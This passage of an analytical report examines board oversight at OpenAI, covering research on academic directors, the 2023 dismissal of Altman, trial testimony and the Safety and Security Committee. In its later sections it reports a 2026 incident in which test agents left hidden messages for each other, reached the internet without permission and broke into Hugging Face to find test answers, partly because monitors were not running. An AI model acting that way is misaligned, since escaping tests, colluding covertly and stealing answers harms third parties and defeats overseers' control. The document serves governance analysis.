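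Profitability, measured by return on assets, fell by about 1 per cent over two years at companies that had had academic directors, relative to those that hadn't. If that means one percentage point, the loss is surprisingly big, because the average return in the sample of resignations was only about 3 per cent. Something else probably affected these companies as well.

Investors reacted more strongly to a professor's departure when the professor had no job outside the university, when the board had fewer independent members, and when the chief executive was also its chair. They didn't react much more strongly at companies that spent heavily on research, or when the professor had an engineering degree or a doctorate. This suggests that investors valued professors more for keeping an eye on management than for their specialist knowledge. For OpenAI, it supports having a professor on the board,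 but not particularly a professor of machine learning.

This evidence calls for caution. Investors reacted much more strongly to professors who also held national or provincial leadership posts, so they were sometimes reacting to the loss of political connections. Chen and colleagues also note that many Chinese companies appoint only the minimum number of independent directors, which suggests that they do so just to comply with the rules. About 35 per cent of independent directors in China are academics, so a Chinese company often appoints a professor where an American one would appoint a retired executive.

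After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, new American rules forced some companies to add outside directors. Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas used those rules as a natural experiment in their 2010 study. Adding outsiders improved performance where outsiders could easily learn about the business, and made it worse where they couldn't. AI developers are among the hardest companies for an outsider to understand. Kolter's technical training and his right to see the company board's papers should help with that.

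### How much of this applies to AI safety

Most of these researchers measured profit, market value or patents. A good safety director may have to reduce the first two.

Suppose the SSC delays a model for three months. The company loses the same sales whether the model would have been harmless, in which case it gains nothing from the delay, or would have helped someone attack a power grid. Nobody sees the attack that didn't happen, so both decisions look like the same mistake in the data these researchers use.

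Evidence on AI expertise has the same limitation so far. Researchers at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research reported in 2025 that companies whose boards understood digital technology and AI had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points above that of their peers. Successful technology companies are also the most likely to attract such directors, so the directors' expertise may not explain the difference. The figure also measures how profitably a company uses AI, and a board can be excellent at that while being careless about releasing a dangerous model.

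The findings about honest accounts probably apply best to AI companies. Managers want both their accounts and their safety tests to look good, and a director used to questioning evidence may make it harder for them to exaggerate either. But accounting has agreed standards and professional auditors, while AI developers still design many of their own safety tests, so the director's task at OpenAI is harder and doing it well may be more valuable.

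The two Chinese studies differ on how much one professor can do against a powerful chief executive. In one, investors minded losing a professor most when the chief executive also chaired the board. In the other, professors affected environmental work mainly at companies with less powerful chief executives. Professors may therefore be less effective at the companies that most need oversight. Altman doesn't chair either of OpenAI's boards, but he has survived one attempt to remove him.

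Professors were also usually a small minority on the boards in these studies. They made up about 5 per cent of the average board in the sample Cho and colleagues used, and the researchers measured the professors' influence on the company as a whole. But Kolter chairs a committee that can halt a release, and no result from the S&P 1500 shows how a professor uses that sort of power.

An expert may not need a board seat, since OpenAI could hire Kolter as a consultant. The nearest evidence is a 2014 study of lawyers, described by CLS Blue Sky Blog, in which non-financial companies with a lawyer on the board had a Tobin's Q 9.5 per cent higher than those without one. The study suggests that hiring outside lawyers wouldn't produce the same benefit, because it came from the lawyer's position as the other directors' equal. Companies choose their directors, so the lawyers may not have caused the difference,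 but the explanation is plausible because it is more awkward to ignore a colleague who votes than a consultant.

### Experts on bank boards

Banks are a closer comparison to AI companies than the average listed company is. They take technical risks that most directors struggle to understand, and a bad enough failure hurts people who never did business with them. The risks may also go unnoticed for years while profits look excellent.

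Probably the most useful study is a 2014 paper by Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson. They examined how much financial expertise the independent directors of American banks had before the crisis of 2007–08, and how the banks fared. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. They performed slightly better while times were good and considerably worse once the crisis began.

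The researchers considered whether powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts to approve their plans, but found that this didn't explain the result. They thought the experts had supported the extra risk because it looked good for shareholders at the time. Directors who understand complicated securities may also be more comfortable with them.

The same could happen at an AI company. A director who understands how a model works may be more inclined to believe that its engineers can control it, and someone who has spent a career building AI systems probably wants to see what the next one can do. This suggests that an expert's duties matter as well as their knowledge. The bank directors served shareholders, who stood to gain from the risk. Kolter and Christiano serve only the Foundation, and the mission-only rule forbids them to consider profits in a safety decision.

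A 2013 study by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli is more encouraging about oversight, though it wasn't mainly about directors. They scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's, how experienced the directors on the risk committee were, and how often the committee met. Banks that scored well before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less exposure to extreme losses.

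Experienced directors were only one part of that score. Much of the rest depended on having a senior executive who worked on risk full-time and had enough standing to argue with the people making money. The SSC has no known staff to fill that role, so even if Kolter asks the right question about an evaluation, he may have to rely on the company for the answer.

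## What boards with academic members have known and stopped

OpenAI's nonprofit board also relied on the company for answers in 2023, although it had much more legal power than the SSC has now. It was OpenAI's only board, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive. One of its six members, Helen Toner, worked at a university research centre. The others were McCauley, D'Angelo, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

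Much of what outsiders know about that board comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity's purpose. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury did not decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. The former directors testified under oath, but they were on one side of a long-running dispute.

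### What the directors didn't hear from management

Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial from the courtroom, quotes her as saying she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Toner took this as a sign that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company. Taylor and Summers had defended the launch in 2024, pointing out that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research project and built it on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to become so popular, so the failure to tell the board may have been careless rather than deceptive.

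Testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, is harder to dismiss. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati could check his claim because she worked with the company's lawyers. A director who attends a few meetings a year is unlikely to discover a skipped review unless someone inside the company mentions it.

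Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about a model that skipped a review but hadn't posed a huge risk in itself. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company.

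The directors eventually got much of their information from Altman's colleagues. In 2023, Sutskever wrote them a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying" and accusing Altman of setting executives against one another. He confirmed this in court, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Toner said the decision to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever approached her. She said no single event caused it and described a pattern that included Altman's "resistance of board oversight". McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra. Altman rejected all this on the stand. When Musk's lawyer asked if he was completely trustworthy, he paused and said, "I think so," according to The Mendocino Voice.

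Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit governance. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, because safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission. He said a board also can't accept a chief executive giving it incomplete or unreliable information.

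Schizer was giving an opinion on facts that Musk's lawyers had supplied, and by his own estimate he had earned at least $300,000 from the case. Piedmont Exedra reports that a lawyer for Microsoft, another defendant, attacked him for knowing nothing about AI technology. Schizer answered that he didn't need to know about AI to say what a nonprofit board's responsibilities are. He was right about that, since any director can object when a company skips a safety review, even without the technical knowledge needed to judge one.

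### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023, a few weeks before the dismissal, Georgetown published the paper on costly signals that Toner had co-written. One passage compared OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. Toner and her co-authors wrote that by waiting, Anthropic had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off.

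That November, the *New York Times* reported that Altman had complained to Toner about the paper and then emailed colleagues about it. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and he thought the paper could do real damage. He wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic work.

According to *The New Yorker*, Altman then approached other directors one by one about replacing Toner, and when they compared notes, some felt he had misrepresented their colleagues' views. Someone who knew Altman's side told the magazine that he had been clumsy but hadn't tried to manipulate anyone. Brockman testified in 2026 that he had supported removing Toner but gave no reason, according to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*. He had also wanted D'Angelo to leave the board, or at least to stay out of some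 decisions, after D'Angelo's company launched a competing chatbot.

Altman had a reasonable case. A director reads confidential papers, so readers may assume that her criticism rests on inside knowledge, and a regulator could quote it against the company. Other directors and staff may speak less freely if they expect their disagreements to appear in a journal. A director who thinks the company has behaved badly can say so in the boardroom, where she also has a vote. Toner could have left the passage to her co-authors, or at least warned the board about it before publication.

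Toner's legal duty was to the nonprofit and its mission, which is to benefit humanity. OpenAI's Charter promises to help a rival in some circumstances, so a favourable sentence about Anthropic was hardly disloyal to that mission. The passage discussed publicly reported events. She was also on the board partly because she studied how governments and companies compete over AI. If OpenAI could decide what she published on that subject, her research would be less useful to everyone, and she would be a less independent director.

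On balance, Toner was entitled to publish, though she could easily have given notice. Academic freedom mainly protects scholars from their own universities, and it doesn't oblige a board to keep a director whose work it finds damaging. If Altman thought the paper made her unfit to serve, he should have told the whole board and asked for a vote.

Kolter could easily face the same problem, because attacking AI models is part of his research. His team informed the companies before publishing its 2023 attack on chatbots' safeguards. If his laboratory found a similar flaw in OpenAI's newest model, he would have to decide how long to wait before publishing, and whether anything he had learned on the SSC had helped find it. A sensible agreement would give OpenAI notice and time to fix the flaw but no power to block the paper. OpenAI hasn't published any such agreement with Kolter.

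### How staff and investors reversed the dismissal

On 17 November 2023 Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Murati became interim chief executive.

Employees had strong reasons to object. Many admired Altman, and his dismissal put in doubt an imminent sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to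 accept Microsoft's offer.

Sutskever signed it too. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he testified he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. According to the *New York Times*, when OpenAI's executives warned that the board's decision could destroy the company, Toner replied that this might be consistent with its mission.

Her remark angered many employees, but its reasoning is sound in principle. A charity set up to make AI benefit humanity, not to preserve one business, could serve its purpose by closing a dangerous laboratory. In practice, most of the staff would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft, which had no such mission, so the board could have ended OpenAI's work without making AI any safer.

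By 22 November the directors had agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience", Piedmont Exedra reports.

On a podcast that came up at the trial, Altman said that the board had "the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work", according to California Insider. He called this a governance failure of its own. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he added that the old board had fired him, rehired him and then appointed its successors. So the directors formally made every decision, but employees and investors could make the firing untenable.

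The board made matters worse for itself by explaining so little. Some of its evidence came from executives who still worked for Altman, and publishing it might have exposed them. But hundreds of people were never likely to risk their jobs and savings on the basis of one sentence about candour.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and Taylor and Summers, an academic, oversaw the inquiry. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It also found that the old directors had lost trust in him and that worries about product safety hadn't caused their decision.

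That last finding can be misleading, because Toner and McCauley complained that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, and directors who can't rely on the chief executive can't rely on his account of safety either. That is a serious problem even if nobody shows that a particular model was dangerous.

### The two delays the SSC requested

The SSC's power is narrower than the old board's, which may make it easier to use, because holding back a model for a few weeks is unlikely to make 700 people threaten to resign.

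Kolter gave the only public account of how often the committee has delayed model releases when he testified in court on 12 May 2026. He said it had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Not For Private Gain quotes more of the transcript, in which Kolter said that "many other times" the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which delayed the launch. He also said that the company hadn't pushed back.

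The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. Suppose OpenAI wants to launch a model on a Thursday, and on Monday Kolter asks for the results of a test that nobody has run. Most teams will run the test rather than go into the final review without an answer, and Kolter won't have had to win a vote or accuse anyone of recklessness. Staff who expect such questions may also run the test before he asks, and the committee's records would never show the delay they avoided.

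OpenAI has not disclosed which models the SSC delayed, for how long, or why. Nobody outside the company knows whether it changed the models before releasing them, whether the committee was unanimous, or whether either delay came after the restructuring. Two formal requests could be a large or small share of the committee's reviews, because OpenAI (2025) has described it as overseeing "major model releases" without saying how many it reviews. OpenAI released more than a dozen models between September 2024, when the committee became independent, and Kolter's testimony.

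The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because managers may respect the committee or it may have asked only for delays they could easily accept. Making a company wait three months before its biggest launch of the year would be better evidence of the committee's authority than getting an extra week on a minor model.

In July 2025 Altman said OpenAI was postponing a model that anyone would be able to download, because it needed more safety tests. It isn't clear from the announcement whether this was one of Kolter's two delays or whether managers decided on it themselves.

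Kolter's testimony also helped OpenAI defend itself against the charge that its nonprofit no longer controlled the business. He was under oath, so there is little reason to doubt his figure of two. But neither side at the trial needed to find out whether two was enough.

Most decisions on safeguards begin with OpenAI's staff. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. According to Lopatto and Field, Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. At 40 hours each, they would work 8,000 hours a week. At five hours a week each, the company's estimate for an outside director in 2024, four committee members would have 20 hours between them for all their board work. They can examine only a tiny part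 of what the staff do, so it matters a great deal who decides what reaches them.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident, and when

The 2026 incident tested this, because the first warnings appeared weeks before the serious damage. Agents that escaped from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for the answers to the tests. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack, according to Not For Private Gain.

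The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which it published with a technical report on 26 August. A letter to Altman from the Texas congressman Greg Casar (Casar, 2026) gives the dates of several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, as far as published accounts show |
|---|---|---|
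| 12 May | Agents began leaving messages for one another | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 26 May | Agents first reached the internet without permission | An internal team, which saw signs of this and of the messages in late May |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity | Security responders, who let the tests continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an internal service failed | The security team and the leaders of the response, who didn't grasp what the agents had been doing |
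| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's staff, who detected and stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, though not yet that OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated an alert and traced the attack to its own models | OpenAI's security team |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its responsibility | The public; the SSC was receiving briefings |

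According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report showed that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI hasn't said when Altman or Brockman first learned of the problem. Both presumably knew by 21 July, when the company made its announcement. Fortune (2026) reports that two days later Brockman avoided journalists' questions, saying OpenAI was still investigating.

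The gap in the record on the SSC matters more. The July announcement describes the company as "regularly briefing" the committee on its new security controls, so the committee knew something by about then. OpenAI hasn't published the date of the first briefing. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether the committee had heard about any of the earlier failures.

It very probably hadn't heard about the activity of late May. OpenAI admits that the leaders handling the July response didn't understand the significance of what another team had seen, and a warning that failed to reach them is unlikely to have reached part-time directors. It is less clear whether it had heard about the incident of 5 July. Staff knew they had a security problem serious enough to open a formal incident, and a reporting rule could have required them to tell Kolter that day. The agents broke into Hugging Face less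 than a week later.

Kolter might also have caught the weakness without any warning. OpenAI hadn't run its monitors on these tests. It later concluded that the current version of those monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A specialist could have asked at any meeting that spring which of OpenAI's tests ran without monitoring. Kolter may have asked, but if he did, neither the answer nor anything he did about it has become public.

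In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about the most important risks to the business. The case concerned Blue Bell, a Texas company whose contaminated ice cream killed three people in 2015. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for discussing food safety. A shareholder alleged that managers had received worrying reports about hygiene for years and that the board's minutes contained no sign of them. The court let the case against the directors go ahead.

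OpenAI was better prepared than Blue Bell because it had a safety committee led by a specialist. But a committee learns about an emergency only if staff have to report it. In its August account, OpenAI promises clearer rules on when employees must raise a concern and who can stop a test, but it doesn't mention when anyone must tell the board. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) describes the interim procedure. Automated alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is much too fast for a committee to take part, so the directors' job is to make sure the procedure exists and to hear promptly when someone uses it.

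### The committee's part in what followed

According to Fortune, OpenAI told journalists on 24 July that it was carrying out its review with outside advisers "and with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". It also promised to go over the results with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. But the company's long account of 26 August doesn't mention the committee, so readers can't tell what the oversight involved.

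An overseer might have questioned the decision to limit what outside investigators could see. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour and published their own report. Casar complained that they had only six days of supervised access and could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the first warnings in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The SSC may have asked for wider access, approved the limits or never discussed them. Casar listed nine groups of questions that OpenAI hadn't answered, and none was about the board.

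The next table separates the decisions that followed from what OpenAI has disclosed about the committee's part in them.

| Decision | Whom public accounts credit | The SSC's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter controls on research systems, July | The company | Received regular briefings |
| Review of the incident, July and August | The company, with outside advisers | Oversight, without details |
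| Pause in some training, August | The company | Unknown |
| Rewriting the Preparedness Framework, from August | The company | Unknown |
| Pause in training and evaluation, 20 September to 1 October | The company | Unknown |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's researchers and its head of safety systems | Unknown |
| New review rules, November | The company | Unknown |

The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for results, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes that month's changes to the company, which was also responding to evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that its largest planned run was still on hold, and it restarted its largest run two days later, according to Not For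 Private Gain. The restart arguably needed the committee's attention more than the pause did, because someone then had to decide that the new safeguards were good enough. OpenAI hasn't said whether the SSC approved the restart.

It would be wrong to count the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra as a third delay of the kind Kolter described in court, although it looks most like one. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was holding the model back because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Both this article and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describe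 the decision as the company's. The committee might have asked for the delay, agreed with it or simply been told about it.

Company-led delays may still reflect the SSC's influence, because researchers who know that Kolter will question them have a reason to stop a weak model before it reaches him. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. It was still recovering from the Hugging Face incident and had just paused training for a second time, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day.

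The rules of November 2026 could let the committee intervene earlier. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. The company hasn't made clear whether the committee votes at the first review, receives the results or has no part in it. A vote would give Kolter and Christiano a valuable earlier say, but if the committee only hears about the review afterwards, their power still begins mainly at release.

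### What a silent committee might mean

A delay is good evidence that a board uses its power. Kolter's two requests show that the SSC has done more than approve whatever managers brought it, and the November 2023 vote shows that a board with an academic member was once willing to go much further. Neither shows whether the board acted often enough, because outsiders don't know how many dangerous decisions it let through.

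Silence is much harder to interpret. If the SSC didn't publicly object when OpenAI resumed testing in July, it may have looked at the evidence and agreed, or nobody may have told it there was anything to decide. It may also have objected and lost, since its proceedings are confidential.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how little outsiders can learn from not hearing of an objection. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that staff told the committee about a problem in time, a 60 per cent chance that it objected if told, and a 20 per cent chance that the public hears about an objection. If the public hears of none, the chance that the committee knew falls only from 50 per cent to 47. If every objection became public, hearing of none would lower that chance to 29 per cent, and people would have good reason to ask why nobody had told the directors.

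OpenAI's annual mission report could give the number of releases the SSC reviewed as well as the number it delayed. That would make the committee's silence more informative without revealing security secrets. For the Hugging Face incident, the most useful fact would be the date someone first told Kolter that agents had reached the internet without permission. California's lawyers, who are already suing OpenAI over the incident, are in a good position to ask for that date.
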